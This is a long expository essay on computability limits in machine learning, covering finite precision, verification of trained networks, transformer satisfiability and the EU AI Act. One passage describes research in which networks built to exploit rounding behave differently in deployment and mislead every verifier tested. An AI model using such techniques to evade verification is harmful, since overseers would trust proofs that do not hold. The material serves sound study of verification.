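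The guarantee also fails when the data change. If a new scanner doubles the model's errors, the margin of 2.0 mm covers only patients whose error would previously have been at most 1.0 mm, which was true of four of the nine calibration cases. Coverage may then fall from 80% to less than half, and nobody will notice until someone measures the true diameters. PAC guarantees have the same weakness, since they assume that future inputs come from the same distribution as the examples. If the inputs change but the true threshold stays the same, the never-wrong threshold learner may abstain more often, but any answers it gives will still be correct.

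### Bounds on the size of the failure set

Boche and colleagues consider guarantees on the share of inputs an algorithm gets wrong, but set them aside because they see no established algorithmic framework for analysing them and because they want guarantees for individual inputs.

The paper's appendix mentions one possible framework, *recursive approximability*. Given a number n, a program must always stop and decide whether an input is in a set, but it may be wrong on inputs of total measure below 2⁻ⁿ, where measure generalises length and probability. Semi-decidability instead requires the program to be right whenever it answers, but lets it run forever on inputs outside the set. The set left after removing ever smaller intervals from [0, 1], for example, is recursively approximable but not semi-decidable.

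Computable PAC learning is another such framework and has grown considerably since 2020. Ackerman and colleagues extend it to continuous inputs and construct a PAC learnable class for which no computable learner both outputs only hypotheses from the class and has a computable sample size. *On the Computability of Multiclass PAC Learning* (2025) treats problems with more than two labels and cites extensions to online learning, where examples arrive one at a time, and to learning that must withstand adversarial changes to the inputs.

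Guarantees for individual inputs are harder to obtain. A failure rate below 2⁻ⁿ does not show whether the current input is one of the failures. With two labels, a program that could always determine whether a label was wrong could also compute the correct labels, by switching the wrong ones. So if no program can compute the correct labels, no program can always detect the failures.

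## What finite precision changes

The theorems about real numbers assume that a program can request its input to any precision, but actual computers store numbers with finite precision. Double precision, the usual format for scientific computing, uses 64 bits per number and so can represent at most 2⁶⁴ values. Neural networks often use only 8 or 16 bits per number. One could therefore reasonably object that uncomputability over the real numbers may not matter for such machines.

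Boche and colleagues examine this objection using *quantization*, which replaces real numbers with values from a fixed grid. In the simplest form, every value is a multiple of one step, such as 0.01. Each value can then be represented by a whole number of steps, which a program receives exactly. The program can test whether two of these numbers are equal, and the proof that computable functions must be continuous no longer applies.

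### Relearning a network with whole-number weights

If a hidden network's weights and data are whole numbers, a program given the architecture can fit the data exactly (Theorem 4.9 of Boche and colleagues). The activation must be computable on whole numbers, as ReLU is. The program searches through a list of networks, as in the approximate version for real numbers, but this list contains the hidden network itself, so the search ends with an exact fit.

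With finite precision, the result no longer depends on how the data are represented. The steep, low spikes that made every training algorithm fail also can't occur, because a ReLU network with whole-number weights can't produce an output between 0 and 1 from whole-number inputs.

The guarantee still covers only the training data. The networks ReLU(x − 10) and ReLU(x − 11) agree on all whole numbers up to 10 but differ at 11, so data limited to those numbers cannot distinguish them. Theorem 4.8 guarantees recovery of the hidden function on all inputs, but only for a data set chosen to suit the hidden network. The proof encodes the network's weights in a single input. For example, the weights 3, 1 and 4 become 2³ · 3¹ · 5⁴ = 15,000, and the learner factorises this number to recover them. Negative weights need a slightly different code. The learner does not use the hidden network's outputs,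 so this is closer to transmitting the weights than to learning them. Boche and colleagues present the theorem as the negation of their real-valued result, but a similar trick already works with computable real numbers.

If we fix the inputs before choosing the hidden network, every training algorithm fails for some network with real weights. If each weight instead has only 256 possible values, there are finitely many networks, so some finite set of inputs distinguishes all their functions. A program can recover the exact function from the outputs on that set.

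Trying all networks is still impractical, and finite precision does not always make training easier. In *Why ReLU?* (2026), Doron-Arad and Mossel study the problem of deciding whether any weights bring the loss below a given level. With real weights, this is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, even for one hidden layer. If the weights must be fractions whose length is at most polynomial in the size of the problem, it is NP-complete for ReLU networks, which is still hard, but a program can check proposed weights quickly.

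For activations such as x², the bit version is harder. Doron-Arad and Mossel prove that training deep networks of this kind is at least as hard as counting all solutions of an NP problem, which is probably much harder than finding one. Even computing the sign of a single slope of the loss is probably intractable, although it is easy in a model where each operation on real numbers takes one step. The difficulty arises because each squaring roughly doubles the number of digits. Starting with 3 and squaring 40 times gives a number with more than 500 billion digits. In a ReLU network, each layer adds only a limited number of digits. Rounding every intermediate value to a fixed length also keeps the evaluation fast, but the network then computes a different function.

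### A lookup table for every image

Boche and colleagues prove that every classifier on a bounded grid is computable (Proposition 4.11). A bounded grid has finitely many points, so a program can store the correct label for each and look it up.

MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, uses greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 brightness levels. This format allows 256⁷⁸⁴, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸, different images. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so nobody can build the table. A much shorter program might do the same job, but the proposition does not guarantee that one exists. There are far fewer short programs than ways of labelling the images, so most labellings have no program much shorter than the table, though sensible labellings may be exceptions.

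Writing down the table also requires knowing the right labels. Suppose each number from 1 to a million is labeled by whether the program with that number halts. This classifier is computable because one of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible tables is correct, but the proposition doesn't help us find out which one. Similarly, it guarantees that some program classifies small images perfectly, but it provides no method for obtaining that program from examples.

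### Whole numbers without a limit

Undecidability returns if the grid is unbounded. No program can label every whole number n by whether program n halts, even though it receives each n exactly. Boche and colleagues consider unbounded grids atypical of practical classification. They also believe, but have not formally proved, that undecidability is rarer on whole numbers than on real numbers. Most classifiers of whole numbers are uncomputable, because there are uncountably many classifiers but only countably many programs. Many useful ones are still computable, whereas only constant classifiers are computable on the whole real line.

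Text is the most familiar unbounded discrete domain. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) studies whether a given transformer, the type of network behind most language models, accepts any input at all. For one class of transformers, no program can always answer this question. It becomes decidable if the inputs have a maximum length, or if certain transformers calculate with a fixed number of bits. In both cases, the computation needed for an answer can still grow beyond any practical limit.

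### Whether the rounded problem matches the original

Solving a rounded problem perfectly helps only if its answers are close to those of the original problem. Proposition 4.12 of Boche and colleagues gives a case where no program can check this. For a function f on the real line, let f̂(x) be the value of f at the whole number nearest to x, with halves rounded down. The proposition states that if f is not computable, then for every sufficiently small ε, no program can decide for each x whether |f(x) − f̂(x)| < ε.

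As stated, this is false. Let f be the rounding function itself. It jumps at ½, so it is not computable, but f̂ equals f, and a program that always answers "yes" is correct. The check can also be impossible when f is computable. If f(x) = x and ε = 0.1, the correct answer changes from "yes" to "no" at x = 0.1, and no program can decide which side of 0.1 a real number is on. An approximate check with some tolerance would still work here.

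The reasoning that Boche and colleagues give before the proposition leads to a correct version. Suppose that for every ε, a program could supply a grid with spacing h and a way to compute a value for each grid point p that is within ε of f(x) for every x less than h away from p. We could then compute f(x) to within ε by approximating x well enough to pick a grid point less than h away and returning its value. So if f is not computable, no program can supply such grids for every ε.

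If f jumps by 1 somewhere, the rounded problem is unfaithful at the jump, however fine the grid. Inputs on both sides of the jump are close to the same grid point, and no value is less than ½ away from both answers. For particular tasks, a certificate that the rounded problem is faithful can be easy to obtain, for example when the gap between classes is known to be wider than the grid spacing.

### When rounding changes the right answer

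Suppose a hospital treats tumours larger than 10 mm, and its software stores diameters in whole millimetres. Diameters of 9.6 mm and 10.4 mm are both stored as 10. Whichever label the software gives to 10 will be wrong for one of these patients, and no later computation on the stored value can correct it. If the software stored diameters in steps of 0.01 mm, this could happen only to diameters within 0.005 mm of the threshold.

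Double precision makes the affected band extremely narrow but does not remove it. In the linear program that Bastounis and colleagues used to test linprog, the coefficients are 1 and 1 − g, and the only solution is (1, 0). Just below 1, double-precision numbers are 2⁻⁵³ apart, so if g is 2⁻⁵⁴ or less, the computer stores 1 − g as 1. The stored coefficients are then equal, which makes (0, 1) a solution too. Even a flawless solver may return (0, 1), which is √2 away from the solution of the original problem. linprog's errors began at much larger values of g, which the computer still stored exactly.

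Rounding can even reverse the order of two coefficients. In the version with the constraint a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ = 1, let a₁ = 0.1 + 0.2 and a₂ = 0.3 + 10⁻¹⁷. Since a₂ is larger, the solution has x₁ = 0. In double precision, a₁ comes out about 4 · 10⁻¹⁷ above 0.3 and a₂ about 10⁻¹⁷ below it. The stored problem therefore has a single solution, but with x₂ = 0 instead of x₁ = 0.

The outcome also depends on how the hardware handles results outside the range of its number format. With 8-bit integers from −128 to 127, the sum 100 + 100 becomes 127 on a machine that stops at the largest value and −56 on one that wraps around. *When Can Depth Replace Precision?* (2026) treats such conventions as different computational resources. Under suitable conditions, it bounds the total deviation from exact arithmetic by adding separate terms for rounded weights, accumulated sums, stored results and values that are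 cut off. The bound does not apply to machines that wrap around unless a separate proof shows that no wrap occurs.

### Tasks that are discrete from the start

Boche and colleagues conclude that whether quantization solves the problem depends on the ground truth, or whatever defines the correct answers. In chess, a position is a finite arrangement of pieces, and the rules determine exactly which moves are legal and who wins, so nothing is rounded. A program can in principle find a best move by searching all continuations, and the only obstacle is time.

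Program code is also exact. A compiler can always decide whether a text follows the grammar of a programming language, but whether a program ever stops is undecidable, even though both questions are about the same text. For ordinary text, there may be no agreed correct answer. A summary can be good or bad, but no rule defines "good" as a function that could be computable or uncomputable.

A medical scan file contains finitely many pixel values, but the patient's tissue varies continuously. If the correct label is the one a fixed panel of doctors would give the file, the task is discrete, and a table of their verdicts would solve it. If the correct label depends on the actual tumour, two patients may have identical files and different labels. In that case, the file alone does not determine the correct label, so Proposition 4.11 does not apply. The same problem arises in driving, because a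 camera outputs whole numbers but whether a car can stop in time depends on its real distance and speed.

### Whether the theory predicts floating-point errors

Bastounis and colleagues argue that approximate inputs are normal. Even ⅓ has no finite binary expansion, and Smale called for models "which process approximate inputs and which permit round-off computations". Rounding the input and then solving exactly does not solve this, because the rounded problem's solution may be far from the original's.

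The LASSO tests are the best numerical evidence that the theory describes what happens. Under the strictest settings, the running time grew from 0.02 seconds to 23 minutes as δ, which measures the difference between the matrix's two columns, shrank from 2⁻⁷ to 2⁻¹⁵. This fits a running time proportional to 1/δ², which implies that the unfinished run at δ = 2⁻²⁰ would have taken about 16 days. At δ = 2⁻²⁸, the solver again returned an answer in under a hundredth of a second, with an error of 1.17 and no warning.

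Rounding probably explains the sudden change. The solver has to choose the column that better matches the measurements. A short calculation puts that column's advantage at about 3δ², which for δ = 2⁻²⁸ is too small to register in double precision just below 1. The solver therefore needs more computation as the columns approach a tie, until double precision can no longer distinguish them. The theory predicts this pattern for a method that relies on ever better approximations. It does not predict the result at δ = 2⁻⁷, where the solver's default settings already gave an error of 0.68 but stricter settings solved the problem almost instantly.

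Doron-Arad and Mossel write that models with real numbers can be far from practice. They construct a learning task for which a constant number of examples is enough if the computer handles real numbers exactly, but if it rounds to q bits, the number needed grows at least in proportion to q. So finer rounding does not always approach the ideal case. This criticism applies to models in which a machine handles each real number exactly in one step. It applies less to the theorems about Turing machines, which already assume that programs see only approximations. *Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI* (2026) treats learning on a machine as discrete even if the world is continuous, and does not fully explain how the two fit together.

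The finiteness of computers is a weak objection to computability limits, because the same objection would apply to the halting problem. A computer with one kilobyte of memory and no further input has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states. If it runs for more steps than that, it has repeated a state and will never stop. The halting problem is therefore decidable for this computer, but nobody can wait that long, and programmers still have no practical general method for detecting endless loops.

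A better objection is that the theory does not determine how often failures occur. Boche and colleagues themselves say it is unclear how much uncomputability limits practical performance. In the linprog and LASSO tests, the researchers chose inputs close to a tie, so the tests show how solvers behave near ties but not how often a hospital or a car maker would encounter such inputs.

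## Verifying a single trained network

The impossibility theorems so far concern algorithms that must handle every problem in a family. An engineer putting a network into an aircraft wants a proof that one trained network, with fixed weights, behaves acceptably. No program can determine whether arbitrary programs behave well, but a program can often determine whether a given network meets a written specification. A proof that the network meets the specification does not show that the specification captures the task, which is only partly a mathematical question.

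### Arbitrary programs and Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem, which H. Gordon Rice published in 1953, is about properties that depend only on which output, if any, a program gives for each input, such as "never outputs the command to open the valve". If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can decide for every program whether that program has it.

The proof turns a checker for the property into a solver for the halting problem.

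1. Take a program G that outputs the command on some input.
2. For any program p and input x, write a program R that first runs p on x, ignores the result, and then does whatever G would do with R's own input.
3. If p never halts on x, R never outputs anything, so it has the property. If p halts, R behaves exactly like G and lacks the property.

A checker that was always right about R would therefore determine whether p halts on x. For any other property, we compare a program that runs forever on every input with a program G that differs from it in that property.

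Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, describe how this limits verification tools. A tool needs human help, handles only some programs, or sometimes fails to confirm that a correct program is correct. It should still be *sound*, meaning that whatever it proves is true. Such tools can still be useful. Astrée, for example, checks aircraft software of a few million lines for run-time errors and raises very few false alarms.

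Verification tools for neural networks handle only some programs. A feedforward network has no loops and finishes after a fixed number of operations, so it cannot be a program like R.

### Splitting a network into cases

Researchers check *local robustness* more often than any other property. A network is locally robust at an input with radius ε if it gives the same label to every input whose coordinates each differ from the original's by at most ε. Any such input that gets a different label is a counterexample.

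Consider a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons,

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), score = 2 − h₁ − h₂,

which returns one label if the score is positive and another if it is not. At (0, 0) the score is 2. To check whether the network is robust there with radius 0.9, we can't try every point in the box, but we can split the box according to which neurons are active, meaning that they receive a positive value.

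- If both are active, the score is 2 − 2x₁, which is at least 0.2.
- If only the first is active, the score is 2 − x₁ − x₂, which is also at least 0.2.
- If only the second is active, the score is 2 − x₁ + x₂, again at least 0.2.
- If neither is active, the score is 2.

The score is positive throughout the box, so the network is robust. With radius 1.1, the point (1.1, 0) has a score of −0.2 and is a counterexample.

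Each case is a linear program. Its coefficients are exact fractions, so the accuracy limits for approximate inputs do not apply, and an algorithm can find the exact minimum. The same method can decide whether any ReLU network with rational weights meets any specification made of linear inequalities.

With n neurons there can be 2ⁿ cases, so practical verifiers try to avoid splitting. In the example, each neuron's input lies between −1.8 and 1.8, so its output is at most 1.8 and the score is at least −1.6. This bound is loose because the two neurons reach 1.8 at different corners of the box. A tighter bound uses ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 1.8)/2, which holds for z in this range. Adding this inequality for the two neurons gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + 1.8 ≤ 2.7, so the score is at least −0.7.

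This is still inconclusive, so the verifier splits on the first neuron. If that neuron is inactive, the score is at least 2 − 1.8 = 0.2, so this branch is finished and only the other needs a second split. Without splitting, the crude bounds prove robustness for every box radius below ½ and the linear bounds for every radius below ⅔, although the network is robust for every radius below 1.

### Hard instances and the 2026 competition

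*Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample to a specification is NP-complete. As with training small networks, there is probably no method that is fast on every instance.

Verifying a network can be hard because even a small network can encode a logic puzzle. Let p, q and r be inputs between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for "true". The neuron ReLU(q − p − r) outputs 1 if the clause "p or not q or r" is false, and 0 if it is true. For each input x, two more neurons compute ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − ½), which is zero only if x is exactly 0 or 1. The inputs solve the puzzle when all these outputs are zero, so a fast verifier would also solve such puzzles quickly.

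*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes 100 networks that encode puzzles of this kind. The solvable puzzles are known in advance, so the networks reveal bugs in the verifiers. The competition had thirteen verifiers overall. Its main track contained 3,373 instances, each with a network, a specification and a time limit. The table gives the results of five verifiers in that track.

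| Verifier | Solved | Counterexamples found | Proofs | Wrong or missing counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1,182 | 1,982 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 1,161 | 1,947 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 1,093 | 1,586 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 998 | 1,639 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 1,007 | 544 | 14 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved about 94% of the instances by combining linear bounds with splitting. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier, searches for a counterexample and then tries linear bounds without splitting. It found most of the counterexamples but few of the proofs. Vibecheck's developers created it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

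The competition's networks range from about a hundred parameters to 138 million, and a large language model can have a thousand times as many as the largest of these. Size alone does not determine how hard a network is to verify. Katz and colleagues studied networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft. These have only 300 neurons each, but some of the original checks took days and others never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each check.

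The 94% applies to instances that the participants chose by vote, so we can't expect the same rate elsewhere. One of the organisers tested α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness questions about six image classifiers, all trained to be easy to verify. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per question, about 5% remained unsolved overall, and 14% for one network. That network labelled 85% of the test images correctly, but α,β-CROWN proved for only 60% that the label would stay correct if each pixel changed by up to 2 of 255 brightness levels. Unsolved questions account for at most 14 of the 25 percentage points between these figures, so at least ten must come from actual counterexamples.

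A wrong proof is also harder to notice than a wrong counterexample. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a false claim of robustness may go undetected if no verifier finds a counterexample. The organisers therefore want verifiers to eventually supply proofs that a separate program can check.

### Classifiers that may leave an input undecided

Case-splitting requires exact weights and a piecewise linear activation. Crook and colleagues note that with such activations, a program can decide every specification that uses only sums, products and comparisons of real numbers, although it may take infeasibly long. Extending this result to the sigmoid activation seems to require Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement about the exponential function. Crook and colleagues' own theorems apply to any computable classifier, whatever its architecture, but the classifier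 may run forever on some inputs, and so may the verifier.

For a classifier f, an input x and a radius ε, their verifier for local robustness behaves as follows.

- It returns "constant" if f gives the same label to every input at a distance of at most ε from x.
- It returns "not constant" if two inputs less than ε away from x have different labels.
- Otherwise it runs forever.

Suppose f labels numbers below 1 as 0 and numbers above 1 as 1, and gives no answer at 1. For x = 0.5, the verifier returns "constant" for ε = 0.4 and "not constant" for ε = 0.6. For ε = 0.5 it runs forever, because the region ends exactly at 1.

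The verifier runs two searches in parallel. One runs f on the points in the region with rational coordinates until two different labels appear. The other looks for small balls that together cover the region, where f assigns a single label to each whole ball. Such balls exist because whenever f labels an input, it gives the same label to all inputs close enough to it. If f labels the entire region, finitely many balls are enough to cover it, because the region is closed and bounded.

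Checking that a classifier gives the same label throughout a region can be impossible if the region is unbounded. Let h label a whole number n as 1 if some program p halts within n steps, and as 0 otherwise. We can compute every label of h, but h is constant on all whole numbers exactly when p never halts, which no algorithm can decide for every p. *On the Computability of Robust PAC Learning* (2024) makes the same point for learning theory: a program may be able to compute every label a predictor gives but not whether the predictor is robust at an input.

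Crook and colleagues also show how to compute the radius up to which a label stays the same, which is 0.5 in the example with f. This works if f is undecided only where two labels meet. The paper states a weaker condition, which is not sufficient. If f were also undecided at the single point 0.7, it would be constant only up to a radius of 0.2, while a different label would first appear at 0.5. The paper treats these two numbers as equal. Another of their verifiers examines the training method to determine whether one additional training example, with any label, could change the answer at x. It too may run forever in borderline cases.

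A verifier can also return a set of labels instead of running forever. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) approximates a classifier this way, and an input near a decision boundary might receive the set "cat or dog". Whether a program can always compute the smallest valid sets is an open problem, so the sets may be larger than necessary.

Boche and colleagues cite the work of Crook and colleagues as a positive result that contrasts with their own. The results are compatible because they concern different functions. Boche and colleagues ask for a program that computes the true label of every input, while Crook and colleagues ask only how a given computable classifier behaves. Suppose the true label changes at 1, but a network's label changes at 1.1. No program can compute the true label of every input if 1 is a possible input. The verifier still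 correctly reports that the network's label is constant within 0.04 of 1.05, although that label is wrong throughout this region.

### Transformers and texts of unlimited length

Unlike an image classifier, a language model can take input of any length. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange prove in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* that this can make it undecidable whether a transformer accepts any text at all. Verifying many specifications reduces to this question. For example, to verify that a transformer accepts only texts in which every key has a value, we look for an accepted text in which some key has none.

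The undecidability proof uses tiling puzzles. A puzzle has finitely many types of tile and rules about which types may be neighbours. The task is to fill a triangle of any number of rows, with one tile in the first row, two in the second and so on, starting and ending with given tiles. No program can decide for every set of rules whether a solution exists.

We can write a filled triangle as a text, one row after another. Sälzer and colleagues construct a four-layer transformer that checks such a text. The first two layers compute each tile's row and column from its position. The third uses attention, which combines information from different positions, to compare each tile with its neighbours in the same row and in the next. The last layer combines the results, and the transformer accepts only if every rule holds. It therefore accepts at least one text exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

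The construction works even if the number of bits of precision grows only with the logarithm of the text's length, so the difficulty comes from allowing texts of unlimited length, not from using real numbers with infinitely many digits.

With fixed-width numbers, the question is decidable because the transformer can distinguish only finitely many situations. If it accepts a very long text, we can therefore cut out some stretch without changing the result, so a program only has to try texts up to a certain length. That length may be exponential in the size of the transformer. Sälzer and colleagues prove that checking is NEXPTIME-hard for one broad class of these transformers. NEXPTIME-hard problems provably have no polynomial-time solution, whereas for NP-complete problems this is only a conjecture.

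Even with a length limit, trying every text is infeasible because 50,000 possible word pieces can form about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ texts of 1,000 pieces.

The tiling construction assumes that attention selects only the positions with the highest score. Most transformers instead use softmax, which gives every position some weight, and it is unknown whether the result extends to them. The theorem also allows verifiers that sometimes fail to give an answer.

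### Proofs about real numbers and networks that round

Case-splitting proves a statement about the exact value of the network's formula, but the deployed network rounds after almost every operation, so its output can be very different from that value. Above 2⁵³, double precision can store only even whole numbers, and it rounds 2⁵³ + 1 down to 2⁵³. Suppose a neuron adds 2⁵³, 1, 1 and −2⁵³. If the computer adds them from left to right, it loses both ones and gets 0. If it adds the two ones first, it gets the exact answer, 2. Later layers can amplify this difference enough to change the label.

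In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021), Jia and Rinard used rounding errors to find counterexamples for networks that a verifier had declared robust. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity argue in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) that careful rounding inside the verifier does not fully solve the problem. A verifier can bound the exact output correctly and still fail to bound the output of the deployed network, which depends on the precision and the order of operations. For example, suppose a network starts with a large number, adds 1 twice, and then subtracts the large number. A verifier that adds the two ones first can avoid rounding error and prove that the result is 2, but a deployed network that adds from left to right can lose both ones to rounding and produce 0. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity built networks that detect such differences and behave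 differently in deployment, and these networks misled every verifier they tested.

The competition has the same difficulty in deciding which counterexamples to accept. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that violated the specification slightly, so one verifier's proof and another's counterexample could both count as correct. In 2026 the organisers required the input to satisfy the specification exactly and computed the output with one fixed version of a standard program. If the output missed the specification by at most 0.0001, the verifier still received full points, but the counterexample could not overturn another verifier's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the verdict in borderline cases still depends on how the computer does the arithmetic.

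For an ordinary network, a proof in exact arithmetic can also cover the deployed network if the proved margin is larger than the rounding error. The two-neuron network's score is at least 0.2 throughout the box with radius 0.9. Because the numbers involved are small, rounding in double precision changes the score by less than 10⁻¹⁴. The proof therefore holds for the deployed network, regardless of the order in which it adds numbers. For a large network, we would need a similar bound on the accumulated rounding error, valid for the hardware and software in use.

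### From a specification to a safe system

Local robustness is a weak specification, because a network that gives every image the same label satisfies it. For some systems, however, engineers can derive a specification from what the whole system has to do.

Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, do this for a model of a car in a crosswind. The wind speed changes by at most 1 per time step, and the sensor that measures the car's distance from the middle of the road is off by at most 0.25. At each step a network receives the latest reading s and the previous reading s′, and returns a change of velocity u. The specification is

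|u + 2s − s′| < 1.25 whenever both readings are between −3.25 and 3.25.

Let p and p′ be the true positions for the two readings. Eliminating the velocity from the equations of motion gives

next position = 2(p − s) − (p′ − s′) + (change in wind) + (u + 2s − s′).

The four terms are at most 0.5, 0.25, 1 and 1.25 in size, so the car is always less than 3 units from the middle. The next reading is then within 3.25, and the argument repeats for as long as the car drives. A network verifier only has to prove the inequality for u, and a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs, confirms the rest. The proof, though still valid, no longer applies to the car if the real wind changes by 2 in one step.

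Language has no comparable equation. One of the competition's benchmarks includes a small network that recognises when a user asks a chatbot whether it is human. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifier has to prove that the network gives the right label to every point in a box around several rephrasings of a question. The box contains points that do not correspond to any sentence, and it may miss a rephrasing that nobody thought of. The proof also does not cover the language model that produces the numbers.

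### Systems built from components that halt

Melo and colleagues (2025) respond to Rice's theorem in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They propose that developers build AI models from a finite set of operations already proven to be aligned with what people want, rather than test arbitrary models for alignment. They say the design should also guarantee that the system always halts.

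Developers who build in a property from the start, as in the car example, avoid Rice's theorem because they never have to decide whether arbitrary programs have it. Halting is also easy to guarantee, since we can stop any program after a fixed number of steps.

But halting alone does not make a program's behaviour checkable. The classifier h, which outputs 1 on input n if p halts within n steps and 0 otherwise, always halts, yet no program can determine for every p whether h ever outputs 1. The transformers that check tiling puzzles also halt on every text. Halting does not make a program safe either, because a program can output a harmful command and then stop.

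The hard part of the proposal is therefore proving that the operations are aligned and stay aligned when combined. For the car, this required a precise definition of safety and a separate proof that the network's specification implies it. Without a comparable definition of what people want, a developer cannot state what to prove about the components, whether or not they halt.

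## Legal transparency requirements and other kinds of hardware

Lawmakers often use words such as "transparent" and "accurate" to state what they expect of AI. In *Mathematical algorithm design for deep learning under societal and judicial constraints*, Boche, Fono and Kutyniok (2025) express transparency as a mathematical condition and argue that digital computers cannot always meet it. They also examine whether another kind of computer could.

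### The algorithmic transparency requirement

Under the *algorithmic transparency requirement*, the factors behind an algorithm's decision must be visible to legislators, operators, users and other people it affects. Boche and colleagues regard this requirement as the basis for a right to explanation, which applies it to one person's case, and for accountability, because nobody can assign blame for a decision without understanding how it was made.

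To make this exact, they describe a task by a function f whose inputs include every factor that should matter. An implementation is *transparent* if running the algorithm on a particular kind of machine does not change the function it computes. A digital computer receives a real number through one of its many representations, so a program is transparent if all representations of the same input lead to the same result. For example, a program isn't transparent if it approves a loan when given one sequence of approximations of an applicant's income but rejects it when given another sequence for the same income, because the decision then depends on something other than her income.

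The impossibility result takes only a few steps.

1. Suppose f has one correct output for each input. A correct program turns every representation of x into a representation of f(x), so it is transparent.
2. Such a program exists exactly when f is computable.
3. If f is not computable, no program for it is both transparent and correct.
4. Basis pursuit, a standard method of image reconstruction, has no computable solver for small noise allowances. Hence no transparent algorithm solves it on a digital computer.

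This argument depends entirely on the correctness requirement, because a correct program is automatically transparent. Transparency alone is easy to achieve: a program that always returns 0 is transparent. So is a trained network with computable weights, because it is a computable function, even if it has billions of weights and nobody understands its decisions. Boche and colleagues accept this and call their condition a minimum requirement.

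The definition also excludes some programs that are easy to understand. For example, the approximate test for zero is a few lines long and always returns a true statement, but for some inputs, which statement it returns depends on how the input is represented. Boche and colleagues note that the definition would need adjusting for tasks where several answers are acceptable.

Uncomputability also does not hide the factors behind a decision. For example, no program can apply the rule "fine every driver who exceeds 50 km/h" to every real-number speed, because the correct answer jumps at 50. The rule is still transparent in the ordinary sense, since everyone can see that it depends only on the driver's speed. Traffic police commonly subtract a few km/h from the measured speed before issuing a fine. Some drivers slightly above the limit then avoid a fine, but if the deduction exceeds the measurement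 error, nobody below the limit is fined.

Boche and colleagues also caution that their results may not carry over from image reconstruction to other tasks. In reconstruction, the measuring device is known and determines the correct answer, whereas many real decisions have no clear right answer. They think self-driving cars might succeed without such guarantees by reducing accidents, although liability questions might prevent this.

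### Classification, training and the right to explanation

In *A Computability Approach to Legal Requirements of the EU AI Act*, Boche, Fojtik and colleagues (2024) extend the argument to classification and training. They say a system could earn trust by giving verifiably correct results, by recognising when it cannot solve a task and asking a person for help, or by disclosing the factors behind its decisions. They conclude that legal requirements such as transparency and a right to explanation "may be impossible to satisfy on digital hardware".

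The supporting theorems closely match the results on classification, training and quantization described earlier, and some have the same defects. Theorem 3.1, on classifiers, again omits the condition that the domain must contain a boundary input.

Even a corrected theorem would have little bearing on a right to explanation, because the theorem is about programs that compute the right label for every input and the right covers the decision a system actually made. A program that wrongly rejects an applicant whose income is just above a threshold can still disclose the income figure and the threshold it used. That explanation may even help the applicant contest the decision.

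Boche and colleagues call verifiable correctness a "rather strict" notion of trustworthiness and say that other notions are more practical. They also note that the result depends on the mathematical description of the task, so a different description can avoid the obstacle.

### What the EU AI Act asks of high-risk systems

The European Union's AI Act applies its most detailed requirements to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Its articles demand much less than correct answers on every input, and neither paper bases its argument on the wording of individual articles.

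- **Article 9** requires providers to test a system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". It allows some risk to remain if this is "judged to be acceptable".
- **Article 13** requires a system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Deployers are the organisations that use the system.
- **Article 15** requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". Providers must declare the level of accuracy and how they measured it, and the system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults.
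- **Article 86** entitles people affected by certain decisions to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

None of these articles requires a guarantee for every input. The Act refers to probabilistic thresholds and acceptable remaining risk, which would make little sense if it allowed no errors. A company could test a tumour classifier on representative patients, declare its error rate and meet the accuracy requirement, even though no program can compute the exact boundary between the classes. The theorems therefore do not show that digital systems cannot comply with the Act. They would matter if a technical standard or a court interpreted "appropriate" as requiring a worst-case bound for a task that has none.

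The positive theorems could matter more in practice. The phrase "as resilient as possible" can be read as calling for a comparison with the best available method. Suppose a company sells an image reconstruction network as unstable as AUTOMAP, although an algorithm can construct a stable network of similar quality for the same scans. A regulator could reasonably ask why the company did not use the stable network.

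The duties in Articles 9, 13 and 15 do not apply yet, because an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

### A computer that handles real numbers exactly

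To study other hardware, Boche and colleagues use the *BSS machine*, which Lenore Blum, Michael Shub and Stephen Smale introduced in 1989. Each memory cell holds a real number with all its digits. In one step, the machine can add, subtract, multiply or divide two such numbers exactly, or compare them to choose its next instruction. Its program is finite but may contain real constants, and it must stop after finitely many steps to give an answer.

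A BSS machine can test in a single step whether a number is zero. It can also solve the linear program whose solution jumps, because it can compare the two coefficients exactly and return the correct end. If the coefficients are equal, either end is correct.

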